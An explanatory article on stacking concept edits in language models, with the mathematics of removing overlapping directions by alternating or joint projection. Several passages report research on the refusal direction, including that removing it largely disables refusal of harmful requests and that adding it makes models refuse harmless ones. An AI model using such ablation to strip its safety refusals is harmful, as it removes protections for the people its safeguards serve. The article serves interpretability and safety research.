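# Stacking concept edits in language models: when they compose and when they interfere

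## What is a concept edit, and what counts as composing?

A concept edit changes the internal workings of a language model to target one concept or behaviour, such as truthfulness, social bias or the refusal of harmful requests. It alters the numbers the model computes while it runs, or makes an equivalent change to the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. People who deploy a model usually care about more than one behaviour, so they may want to stack edits, for example one to make answers more truthful and another to stop the model refusing harmless questions. Edits that each work alone may weaken or cancel one another when combined.

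### Activations and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. Almost all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At every point in the stack, the model represents the token in its context as a vector h of d numbers, called an activation. The length d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

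*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a token's activations across layers as a residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it twice.

h′ = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Each layer only adds to this vector, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. An edit at one layer can therefore affect every later layer.

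Most concept edits rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write an activation as

h = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + ε

where each r is a direction of length 1 for one concept, β is the amount of that concept in the activation, and ε is whatever the chosen directions leave out. This is a working assumption, and sometimes a crude one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and finds that they differ: refusals on safety grounds lie closer to one another than to refusals of tasks the model cannot do.

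Researchers can measure how much of a concept an activation h holds by computing its dot product with a direction u of length 1. The dot product, u·h, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, giving a number called the readout along u. A later layer can respond to this readout, and so can a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations.

The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at a given layer and token position, averaged each group and subtracted:

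r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Anything the two groups share cancels out. They repeated this for every layer and for several token positions, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing little else, which is called the refusal direction. A steering vector is a vector added to activations to shift a behaviour, and most steering vectors are differences of this kind. The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives the unit direction u.

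### Adding, removing and setting

With u in hand there are three basic edits.

| Edit | New activation | Readout along u afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + αu | u·h + α |
| Removing | h − (u·h)u | 0 |
| Setting | h − (u·h)u + tu | t |

Adding shifts every activation by the same amount, so a prompt that began with a higher readout than other prompts still has one. Setting removes that difference. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) derives all three edits from one decomposition and gives an example from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Adding the refusal vector at full strength made the model refuse a harmless request for career advice, but at strength zero the model still refused a request to build a botnet. Setting the component instead made the model refuse both requests at one value and answer both at the other.

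Removing is the same as setting with t = 0. Typical activations lie far from the origin, so a readout of zero need not mean that the concept is absent. Marshall and colleagues instead choose t to match the average readout on examples without the behaviour. In a recurrent network from the RWKV family, removing the refusal direction led to gibberish, while setting the component to that average gave coherent text.

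An edit to the weights can have the same effect as an edit to activations. Arditi and colleagues replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − u(uᵀW), which removes the component of W's output along u. They prove that this is equivalent to removing the u component from the activations at every layer and token.

Edits affect each other when their directions overlap. The standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For example, u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Adding 2u to an activation therefore raises the readout along w by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, even if the edit was not meant to change that readout. In general, adding αu changes the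 readout along w by α(u·w). Overlap also affects measurement, because the readout along r₁ equals β₁ only when the other concepts in the activation contribute nothing along r₁.

A readout does not measure behaviour directly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that many nonlinear steps separate an edited layer from the output token.

### Measuring truthfulness, bias and refusal

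The standard benchmark for truthfulness is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions in 38 categories. Some people answer these questions wrongly because of a common misconception, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore passes, so the benchmark also scores informativeness. The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a human.

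Many later studies use a multiple-choice form. *DISCO* (2025), for instance, uses a 791-question revision by the original authors, in which the model chooses between the best correct and the best incorrect answer. Scores in this form need some caution because Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that a simple classifier with six surface features could often tell the right answers from the wrong ones, so a model may gain points without becoming more truthful. They have released a cleaned version.

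Edits for truthfulness go back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention layer. It selected the heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones, then added a multiple of a truth-related direction to those heads' outputs at every step of generation. On Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, truthfulness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, but larger multiples made the model less helpful.

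The benchmark for social bias, BBQ, consists of 58,492 multiple-choice examples that cover nine categories such as age, religion and gender. In one of them a girl and a boy stay behind after maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds a sentence that settles the matter. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, score bias by looking at the answers other than "unknown" and taking the share that fits the stereotype:

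s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is s multiplied by the error rate. Suppose a model answers "unknown" 60% of the time and follows the stereotype in three quarters of its other answers. Then s = 0.5 and the bias score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A score near zero means only that the errors do not lean one way in this sample of US-centred questions. Steering studies do not always use this score. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) reports plain accuracy on BBQ, so two "BBQ results" may be different quantities.

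Refusal is usually measured with two rates: the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model answers, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it refuses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Both rates depend on the set-up. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it.

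Refusal was also among the first behaviours that researchers steered in chat models. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built vectors for seven behaviours from pairs of prompts that were identical except for the final answer letter, and added them at every token after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60, although addition raises the readout by construction. Half a year later, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that removing a single "refusal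 direction" from each model largely disabled refusal, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

A model that declined every question would be perfectly truthful on TruthfulQA, unbiased on the ambiguous half of BBQ and immune to attack. An edit that only makes a model more evasive can therefore look like progress on all three measures, unless a study also reports informativeness, accuracy on the unambiguous BBQ questions and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

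### Four tests of composing

"Composing" has no single meaning in this literature. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether several effects are present at the same time. It combines the scores for each effect with a harmonic mean, which lowers the result when the scores are unbalanced. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This standard suits someone who wants a usable model, but it does not require each effect to be as strong as it was alone, and it leaves out behaviours that nobody tried to steer. Four narrower tests check these properties separately. In them, A and B are two edits and m is a score on some behaviour.

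*The effects add up.* The change in m under both edits equals the change under A alone plus the change under B alone. Benchmark scores, unlike readouts, have a ceiling that can make them fail this test. For example, two edits that each raise a score from 60% to 85% cannot together raise it to 110%.

*The order does not matter.* A then B gives the same m as B then A. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) measure order sensitivity, the absolute difference between the two values of m. Their 417 combinations paired methods for editing facts, compressing models and making them forget material, and the order often changed the outcome substantially. Among concept edits, pure additions at one layer always give the same activations in either order, but removals along overlapping directions generally do not.

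*The first edit still holds after the second.* The score that A targets is the same after A and then B as after A alone. Kolbeinsson and colleagues make this comparison too. If the score differs, that is the simplest form of interference, which is one edit changing the effect of another.

*No other behaviour changes.* Scores that neither edit targets stay the same as in the unedited model, and any change in them is a side effect. Siu and colleagues summarise these side effects as entanglement, the root mean square of the changes across untargeted datasets. Improvements raise this figure as much as declines do, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. Even a single edit can have side effects. In the largest model of each of five families, Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.0 to 3.5 points, while scores on a general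 knowledge test barely changed in four of the five. A study must therefore test each edit alone as well as the pair before attributing a side effect to stacking.

A pair of edits can pass some of these tests and fail others, even in two dimensions. With the same u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), and a starting point h = (1, 1) whose readout along u is 1, suppose A adds 2u and B subtracts 2w. A alone raises the readout along u by 2, and B alone lowers it by 1.2. Together they raise it by 0.8 in either order, so the effects add and the order doesn't matter, but B cancels 60% of A's increase. If u stood for truthfulness and w for refusal, an attempt to reduce refusals would have undone most of the gain in truthfulness, at least as measured by the readout.

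The opposite pattern is just as easy to produce. Suppose A and B both remove u. Each alone lowers the readout from 1 to 0, a change of −1, and applying both also changes it by −1, not −2. The effects do not add up, but this does no harm, because the first removal still holds and the order makes no difference.

Perpendicular edits can still fail some tests. Let A add 2u and let B add v = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to u. Neither edit changes the readout that the other targets, so both effects survive in full. But if a third behaviour depends on the readout along w, the pair raises that readout by 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which is as large as the shift A makes along u.

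## What happens when two directions are removed in turn?

Removing a direction u from an activation sets the readout along u to zero, but removing a different direction afterwards can make that readout non-zero again. The size of this change depends on the overlap between the two directions and on the activation's original readouts along them.

### One pass

Let u and v be directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c = u·v, and let h be an activation. Removing u gives

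h₁ = h − (u·h)u

The readout along u is now zero. The readout along v has changed as well, from v·h to v·h − c(u·h), because the subtracted vector had a component along v. Removing v next gives

h₂ = h₁ − (v·h − c u·h)v

This sets the readout along v to zero, but it also moves the activation along v, which overlaps with u. The readout along u is therefore

u·h₂ = −c(v·h − c u·h)

Suppose c = 0.6 and both readouts start at 1. Removing u lowers the readout along v to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Removing v then subtracts 0.4v, which takes the readout along u from 0 to −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24.

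We can work through the same numbers with explicit vectors. Let u = (1, 0, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (1, 0.5, 2), where the third coordinate stands for everything in the activation unrelated to either concept.

| Step | Activation | Readout along u | Readout along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.5, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Remove u | (0, 0.5, 2) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Remove v | (−0.24, 0.18, 2) | −0.24 | 0 |
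| Remove u again | (0, 0.18, 2) | 0 | 0.144 |
| Remove v again | (−0.0864, 0.0648, 2) | −0.0864 | 0 |

Each cycle after the first leaves 36% of what the previous one left. These cycles start with a readout of zero along v and some readout r along u, so the formula gives c²r, and with c = 0.6, c² is 0.36. A third cycle therefore leaves about −0.031 and a fourth about −0.011.

The remainder after the first cycle can be much larger than in this example. With c still at 0.6, it varies as follows.

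| Starting readout along u | Starting readout along v | Readout along u after removing u, then v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.564 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the readout along v comes entirely from the activation's component along u, so the first removal eliminates both readouts. In the third row, the two edits leave a readout with the opposite sign and more than five times the size of the one they were meant to remove. In the last row, 96% of the original readout comes back.

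The first removal gives every prompt the same readout along u. After the second, this readout varies across prompts again. Whether a classifier could recover the concept from this variation depends on how the two readouts vary with the concept across prompts.

Setting a component has the same problem. If an edit sets the readout along u to s and another then sets the readout along v to t, the first readout ends up at

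s + c(t − v·h − c(s − u·h))

In this example, u stands for truthfulness and v for refusal, and the activation is the same as before, with both readouts at 1. The first edit doubles the truthfulness readout to 2, which also raises the refusal readout to 1.6. The second edit sets the refusal readout to 0, which lowers the truthfulness readout to 2 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.04 and cancels almost all of the gain from the first edit.

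### The effect of order

Removing v first and u second takes the same activation to (0.4, −0.3, 2) and then to (0, −0.3, 2). The readout is then zero along u and −0.24 along v. In either order, the readout is zero along the direction removed last but not along the other.

Written as matrices, the two orders are

Remove u, then v: I − uuᵀ − vvᵀ + c vuᵀ

Remove v, then u: I − uuᵀ − vvᵀ + c uvᵀ

The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, and a product such as vuᵀ turns h into (u·h)v. The two results differ by c(vuᵀ − uvᵀ), which is zero only if c = 0 or if u and v are parallel. Two removals therefore commute, or give the same result in either order, only when the directions are orthogonal or parallel.

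For an activation of length 1 in the plane of u and v, removing the two directions in opposite orders gives results |c|√(1 − c²) apart. This gap is largest, at 0.5, when the directions are 45° apart, and it shrinks towards zero as they become orthogonal or parallel. At c = 0.6 it is 0.48. The part of the example activation in the plane has length 1.12, so the two results are 0.48 × 1.12 = 0.54 apart.

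### Removing both at once

A joint projection removes the whole plane spanned by u and v in one step. It is not enough to measure both readouts and subtract both components. In the example this gives h − u − v = (−0.6, −0.3, 2), and both readouts go from 1 to −0.6, because the subtraction counts the overlap twice. The correct amounts are

h − αu − βv, with α = (u·h − c v·h)/(1 − c²) and β = (v·h − c u·h)/(1 − c²)

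In the example, α and β are both 0.4/0.64 = 0.625, and the result is (0, 0, 2). Both readouts are zero, and the rest of the activation is unchanged.

For any number of independent directions, let W be the matrix whose columns are those directions. The joint projection subtracts W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀh from h. The matrix WᵀW is the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between the directions, and its inverse corrects for their overlaps. *OrthoEraser* (2026) includes a short proof that the subtracted term equals QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 with the same span as the columns of W.

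The second form is easier to compute. The Gram–Schmidt procedure keeps u and replaces v by the part of v that is perpendicular to u, rescaled to length 1:

v′ = (v − cu)/√(1 − c²)

In the example, v′ is (0, 1, 0). Since u and v′ are perpendicular, removing them in either order gives the joint projection.

Several studies of language models remove the span of a set of directions. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses the one-direction formula when a concept has one vector. For a baseline in which several learned features may share a concept, it applies Gram–Schmidt to the most active features and removes their span. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) removes the span of other directions from a steering vector before adding it to the model, to test whether the steering effect depends on what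 the vector shares with them. It recomputes the projection at each layer because the directions rotate between layers.

Removing two directions in turn gives the same result as projecting out both at once only when the directions are orthogonal or parallel. This follows from a general rule, recalled in *Characterizing Arbitrarily Slow Convergence in the Method of Alternating Projections* (Bauschke, Deutsch and Hundal, 2007), that the product of two projections equals the projection onto the intersection of their subspaces if and only if the projections commute.

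A related problem arises in model merging, which combines the weight changes from several separately trained models. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compares two ways of keeping these changes from interfering with each other. The sequential method filters each task's change against those of the tasks before it in the list, so the first task is unfiltered and the last is filtered against all the others. The expected damage to a task's own change therefore grows or stays the same the later the task comes in the list. The joint method filters each task's change against those of all seven other tasks, so the result doesn't depend on their order.

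### Repeating the cycle

In the worked example, repeated cycles bring the activation closer and closer to (0, 0, 2), which is the joint projection. John von Neumann proved that this happens for any two closed subspaces, including infinite-dimensional ones. Let M₁ and M₂ be closed subspaces of a Hilbert space, let M be the set of vectors that lie in both, and let P₁, P₂ and P be the projections onto M₁, M₂ and M. Then for every starting vector h,

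(P₂P₁)ⁿh → Ph as n grows

A Hilbert space is a vector space with a dot product and no gaps, possibly with infinitely many dimensions. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, which is always true in finite dimensions. For concept edits, M₁ is the set of activations whose readout along u is zero, M₂ is the set whose readout along v is zero, and M is the set where both readouts are zero.

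Repeatedly projecting onto two sets in turn is called the method of alternating projections. Ginat (2018), in *The Method of Alternating Projections*, illustrates it with a string and two paperclips. You fold the right end of the string over to the left clip and slide the right clip to the fold, which puts it halfway between the left clip and the right end. You then do the same from the other side. After enough repetitions, the clips divide the string into thirds.

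These folds remove two directions in turn. If x, y and z are the lengths of the three sections, the first fold replaces y and z with their average, which removes the component of (x, y, z) along (0, 1, −1). The second fold removes the component along (1, −1, 0). The cosine similarity of these directions is −0.5, so each full cycle should cut the error to a quarter. Ginat's error bound has this factor, and for a one-metre string, three cycles put the left clip within 1.1 centimetres of its target.

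Mathematicians mostly use the method when the two separate projections are easy to compute and the joint one is hard. For instance, *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026) covers it as a way to find the distance from a matrix to an intersection of sets. In concept edits, the joint projection is rarely hard to compute, since for a few directions it requires one small matrix inversion.

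The theory also covers setting a readout to a nonzero value. Activations whose readout along u equals some nonzero t form a flat set that does not contain the origin. Ginat shows that moving the origin to a point shared by the two directions' sets reduces this case to the one above. Repeatedly setting several readouts in turn is also a way to solve linear equations, which Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937. Each equation fixes one readout of the unknown vector, and one pass through the equations usually does not solve them all.

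### The Friedrichs angle

The speed of convergence depends on the Friedrichs angle between the two subspaces, which lies between 0° and 90°. Its cosine is the largest possible value of a·b, where a in M₁ and b in M₂ are unit vectors perpendicular to everything in the intersection M. Without the perpendicularity condition, any two subspaces that share a line would be at an angle of zero.

Removing the line through u leaves a much larger subspace, M₁, and removing the line through v leaves M₂. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, M₁ and M₂ each have 4,095 dimensions. The convergence theorem is about M₁ and M₂, whereas researchers usually report the cosine similarity of u and v.

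The Friedrichs angle between M₁ and M₂ equals the angle between the lines spanned by u and v. M₁ and M₂ share every vector perpendicular to both u and v, and setting this common part aside leaves only the plane of u and v. In that plane, M₁ is the line perpendicular to u, and M₂ is the line perpendicular to v. Rotating both directions by 90° gives these two lines, and a rotation doesn't change the angle between them. The cosine of the Friedrichs angle is therefore |c|. The sign of c drops out because removing v and removing −v are the same edit. *The Rate of Convergence in the Method of Alternating Projections* (Badea, Grivaux and Müller, 2010) states the general result that any two closed subspaces have the same Friedrichs angle as their orthogonal complements.

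They also give the exact error. If c now stands for the cosine of the Friedrichs angle, then after n cycles

largest error = cⁿ⁺ⁿ⁻¹ = c^(2n−1)

This is the greatest distance between (P₂P₁)ⁿh and Ph for any h of length 1. Nachman Aronszajn proved in 1950 that the distance never exceeds this bound, and Kayalar and Weinert proved in 1988 that some starting vectors come arbitrarily close to it.

For two directions, the exponent comes from counting removals. There are 2n removals in n cycles, but the first has no effect if h is already perpendicular to u. After the first removal, the leftover part in the plane lies along one of the two lines. Each of the other 2n − 1 removals projects it onto the other line, which multiplies its length by |c|. *The rate of linear convergence of the Douglas–Rachford algorithm for subspaces* (Bauschke, Bello Cruz and colleagues, 2013) proves the matching formula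 for stopping halfway through a cycle, where one more removal after n cycles brings the error down to c^(2n).

The table applies the formula to several cosines. Its last column shows the largest readout along u that can remain after one cycle, which is c√(1 − c²) for an activation of length 1.

| Cosine c | Angle | Factor for each further cycle | Cycles until the error is below 1% | Largest readout along u after one cycle |
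|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.01 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.36 | 6 | 0.48 |
| 0.87 | 30° | 0.76 | 18 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.98 | 230 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.998 | 2,302 | 0.04 |

These are worst cases. In the running example, the part of the activation in the plane of u and v has length 1.12, so the bound after one cycle is 0.6 × 1.12 = 0.67, while the actual distance from the joint projection is 0.3. An activation with thousands of dimensions may have only a small share of its length in that plane. An error of 1% relative to the whole activation could then be large relative to the readouts that the edits target.

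Some edits remove several directions at once, for example a whole plane of gender-related directions. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the angle between their closest unit vectors, one from each subspace. The second is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. *Optimal Convergence Rates for Generalized Alternating Projections* (Fält and Giselsson, 2017) uses a basis in which the product of the two projections splits into separate blocks, one for each principal angle. Each block behaves like the two-direction case with its own cosine. The Friedrichs angle is the smallest non-zero principal angle, so its block converges most slowly.

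The error may shrink faster for a particular activation if it has no component in the slowest block. Reich and Zalas (2023) show in *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* that the long-run rate for an activation is the largest squared cosine among the blocks in which it has a component. With three or more subspaces, the pairwise angles no longer determine the error.

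### Very small angles

In infinite dimensions, the Friedrichs angle between two subspaces can be zero even after their common part is excluded. The remaining parts then contain pairs of vectors at angles as close to zero as you like, but no pair at exactly zero. Alternating projections still converge, but Bauschke, Deutsch and Hundal prove that they can do so arbitrarily slowly. For any sequence of numbers below 1 that decreases to zero, however slowly, there is a starting vector whose error after each cycle is at least the corresponding number in the sequence.

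This cannot happen in a language model, whose activations have a finite number of dimensions. As Reich and Zalas explain, in finite dimensions some pair of unit vectors a and b always attains the largest value of a·b in the definition. If that value were 1, a and b would be the same vector, which would lie in both subspaces and so in their common part. This contradicts the definition, which requires a and b to be perpendicular to the common part. The cosine is therefore below 1, so the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every cycle.

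That factor can still be very close to 1. For a small angle θ in radians, cos²θ is about 1 − θ², and getting the error below 1% takes about 4.6/θ² cycles, so halving the angle quadruples the number of cycles. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Polynomial Acceleration of Alternating Projections*, study the same slowdown for curved surfaces. Their method combines several steps using Chebyshev polynomials, which reduces the growth from 1/θ² to 1/θ. Fält and Giselsson speed up the process by removing slightly more than the whole component each time. At c = 0.6, subtracting 1.11 times the component works best, lowering the long-run factor per cycle from 0.36 to 0.11. For a handful of concept directions, neither method is better than computing the joint projection directly.

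The joint projection is less clearly desirable when two directions are nearly parallel. Suppose u and v are two estimates of the same concept from different sets of prompts, with c = 0.99. One pass leaves readouts of at most 0.14 along u and 0 along v, so by that measure both removals have mostly worked. But the activation can still be as far as 0.99 from the joint projection, because the joint projection also deletes v′, the direction in which the two estimates differ. If that difference is sampling noise, deleting v′ removes an arbitrary direction from the model for almost no benefit. If u and v are instead different concepts, v′ is what distinguishes them, and one pass may leave nearly all of the activation's component along v′ in place.

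Comparing the two orders does not show whether either result is close to the joint projection. At c = 0.99, the two results differ by at most 0.14 for an activation of length 1, even though each may be almost 0.99 from the joint projection. If an experiment finds no order effect, the directions may therefore hardly overlap or be almost the same.

### Stopping after one pass

People who stack removals in language models usually make only one pass, removing u and then v before running the model. Von Neumann's theorem describes the limit of repeated passes, so the useful part of the theory for them is the size of the error after one pass (n = 1), which is |c| in the worst case.

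A single pass removes both directions completely if the second direction is computed from activations that already have the first one removed. Suppose v is proportional to a difference of means in the unedited model. Removing u leaves that difference pointing along v − cu, which is perpendicular to u. Removing this direction too is the second step of Gram–Schmidt, so the readouts along both original directions become zero. The example leaves a remainder of −0.24 only because both directions come from the unedited activations.

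In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) use a chain of projections to remove attributes such as gender from the representations of multilingual models. They tried removing directions shared by all languages before language-specific ones, and the reverse. Both orders reduced bias about equally well, even though matrix products depend on order in general. They suggest that the main bias directions are stable whatever the order of removal. Another possible explanation is that their algorithm computes each new direction from data that the earlier projections have already changed. For an attribute with two values, each group of languages contributes a single direction, so the chain amounts to Gram–Schmidt and both orders should remove the same span.

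*Null It Out* (2020), an influential erasure method, trains a classifier to detect a protected attribute, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this for several rounds. Multiplying the projections together would also let rounding errors build up, so the implementation recomputes the joint projection for all the classifiers after every round.

If two directions overlap, removing them in turn from the weights is not equivalent to removing them in turn from the activations at every layer. Arditi and colleagues proved the equivalence for a single direction, and their proof relies on the fact that removing one direction twice is the same as removing it once. The pair "remove u, then v" lacks this property when the directions overlap. Suppose an early layer adds a vector with readouts of 1 along both directions, and c = 0.6. If the edit acts on the weights, that vector goes through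 the pair once, and its readout of −0.24 along u stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. If the edit acts on the running activation, the vector goes through the pair again at each later edit, and after four edits its readout along u is about −0.011. With the joint projection, the two versions are equivalent because applying it twice is the same as applying it once.

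## What changes with three or more edits?

With two directions, a single cosine determines how much one removal disturbs the other. Many concepts take up more than one direction, and these need a list of angles instead. With three or more edits, even a full table of pairwise angles can fail to reveal a large error.

### Concepts that fill a subspace

Suppose one edit removes a subspace A and another removes a subspace B. Their principal angles θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … are the angles between successive closest pairs of unit vectors, aᵢ in A and bᵢ in B:

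cos θᵢ = largest a·b, with a in A perpendicular to a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁ and b in B perpendicular to b₁, …, bᵢ₋₁

The number of angles equals the dimension of the smaller subspace. Reich and Zalas prove that when several pairs of vectors tie, the search's choice among them does not change the angles.

A singular value decomposition finds all the angles at once. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span A, and define R the same way for B. Unit vectors in A and B then have the form Qx and Ry, where x and y have length 1, and their dot product is xᵀ(QᵀR)y. The decomposition factors QᵀR as XCYᵀ, where X and Y have perpendicular unit columns and C is diagonal. The diagonal entries of C are the successive largest values of that dot product, so they are the cosines of the principal angles. The matching columns of QX and RY are the pairs of closest vectors.

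For example, let A be the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let B be the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Someone who estimated B from data would probably find a different basis, such as the sum and difference of those two vectors, rescaled to length 1. Then

QᵀR = [0.71, 0.71; 0.42, −0.42]

with a semicolon between the rows. None of these entries is the cosine of a principal angle, but the singular values are 1 and 0.6 whatever the basis. The planes share a line (θ₁ = 0°) and are otherwise 53° apart, which is their Friedrichs angle.

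Two subspace removals commute if and only if every principal angle between the subspaces is 0° or 90°, because each angle can be treated as a separate two-direction problem. For an activation of length 1, switching the order changes the result by at most the largest value of cos θ sin θ among the angles, which is 0.48 for these planes.

The average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces doesn't determine whether the order of removal matters. Suppose two ten-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. Their average squared cosine is 0.1, and the removals commute. If all ten angles are instead 71.6°, the average is still 0.1, but the results of the two orders can differ by 0.3.

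### Three directions that look well separated

Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be unit vectors with a cosine of −0.49 between each pair (an angle of 119°). Any two are easy to remove, since four cycles of alternating removals bring the error below 1%.

The Gram matrix has 1 on its diagonal and −0.49 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 1.49, 1.49 and 0.02, and their product, the determinant, is 0.044. An eigenvalue near zero means that some combination of the directions almost cancels. Here, the sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ has length 0.245, compared with 1.73 for three perpendicular unit vectors. Equivalently, u₃ lies almost in the plane of u₁ and u₂, with a component of length 0.242 perpendicular to it.

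All three basic edits suffer from this near-cancellation:

- **Adding.** Adding u₁ and u₂ raises the readout along each by 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. Adding all three raises each readout by only 1 − 0.98 = 0.02.
- **Setting.** Raising two of the readouts from 0 to 1 requires a vector of length 2.0. Raising all three requires one of length 12.2, which could easily push the activation far outside its normal range.
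- **Removing.** An activation of length 1 along u₁ + u₂ + u₃ has a readout of 0.082 along each direction. After one pass, the readouts are 0.148, 0.089 and 0, so two of them have grown, and 97% of the activation's length remains. The joint projection would delete this activation entirely.

Testing every pair would show that addition causes a moderate loss and that removal and setting are manageable, but the failure appears only when all three edits are combined.

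Small cosines can produce this pattern. Eleven unit vectors with a cosine of −0.1 between each pair add up to zero, so each one is the negative of the sum of the other ten. In general, N directions with equal pairwise cosines become linearly dependent when that cosine reaches −1/(N − 1).

### Convergence with many subspaces

Repeated cycles still reach the joint projection. Israel Halperin proved in 1962 that for any closed subspaces M₁, …, M_N with common part M, and any starting vector h,

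(P_N … P₂P₁)ⁿh → Ph as n grows

where P₁, …, P_N and P are the projections onto these subspaces and onto M. This extends von Neumann's theorem from two subspaces to any finite number, but it gives no rate.

Because language models work in finite dimensions, the removals need not follow a fixed cycle. They converge to the joint projection in any order, including a random one, as long as each removal keeps recurring. Ginat traces this result to Milan Práger in 1960. Eva Kopecká and Vladimír Müller showed in 2014 that in infinite dimensions, some orders fail to converge even with three subspaces.

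Smith, Solmon and Wagner gave a rate in 1977, in a paper on reconstructing objects from radiographs. Let θⱼ be the Friedrichs angle between Mⱼ and the common part of all the subspaces before it. Then

error after n cycles ≤ (1 − sin²θ₂ sin²θ₃ … sin²θ_N)^(n/2)

The bound depends on the angle between each subspace and all the earlier ones combined, so it can reflect a near-dependence that isn't visible in any pair. When each edit removes one direction, sin θⱼ is the length of the part of uⱼ outside the span of the earlier directions, and the product of the squared sines is the determinant of the Gram matrix. In the three-vector example, the bound is multiplied by √(1 − 0.044) ≈ 0.978 each cycle. For two subspaces, the bound after n cycles is cⁿ, where c is the cosine of the Friedrichs angle. This is weaker than the exact value, c^(2n−1).

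Badea and colleagues replaced the list of angles with one number, which they call the Friedrichs number:

c(M₁, …, M_N) = largest value of [2/(N − 1)] × (sum of mⱼ·mₖ over all pairs) ÷ (sum of all |mⱼ|²)

Here each mⱼ is a vector in Mⱼ perpendicular to M, and the vectors are not all zero. In infinite dimensions, "largest value" means the least upper bound. For two subspaces, the formula gives the cosine of the Friedrichs angle. For any number of subspaces, the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per cycle if the Friedrichs number is below 1, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow if it equals 1. The same paper relates the number to the average of the projections. For removals of single directions, that relation simplifies to

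c = 1 − λ/(N − 1)

where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. In the three-vector example, c = 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99, although no pair of directions has a cosine larger than 0.49 in size.

Later work sharpened the rates that follow from this number. Badea and Seifert (2015), in *Ritt Operators and Convergence in the Method of Alternating Projections*, proved that the error after n cycles is at most

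(1 − 3(N − 1)(1 − c)/N³)^(n/2)

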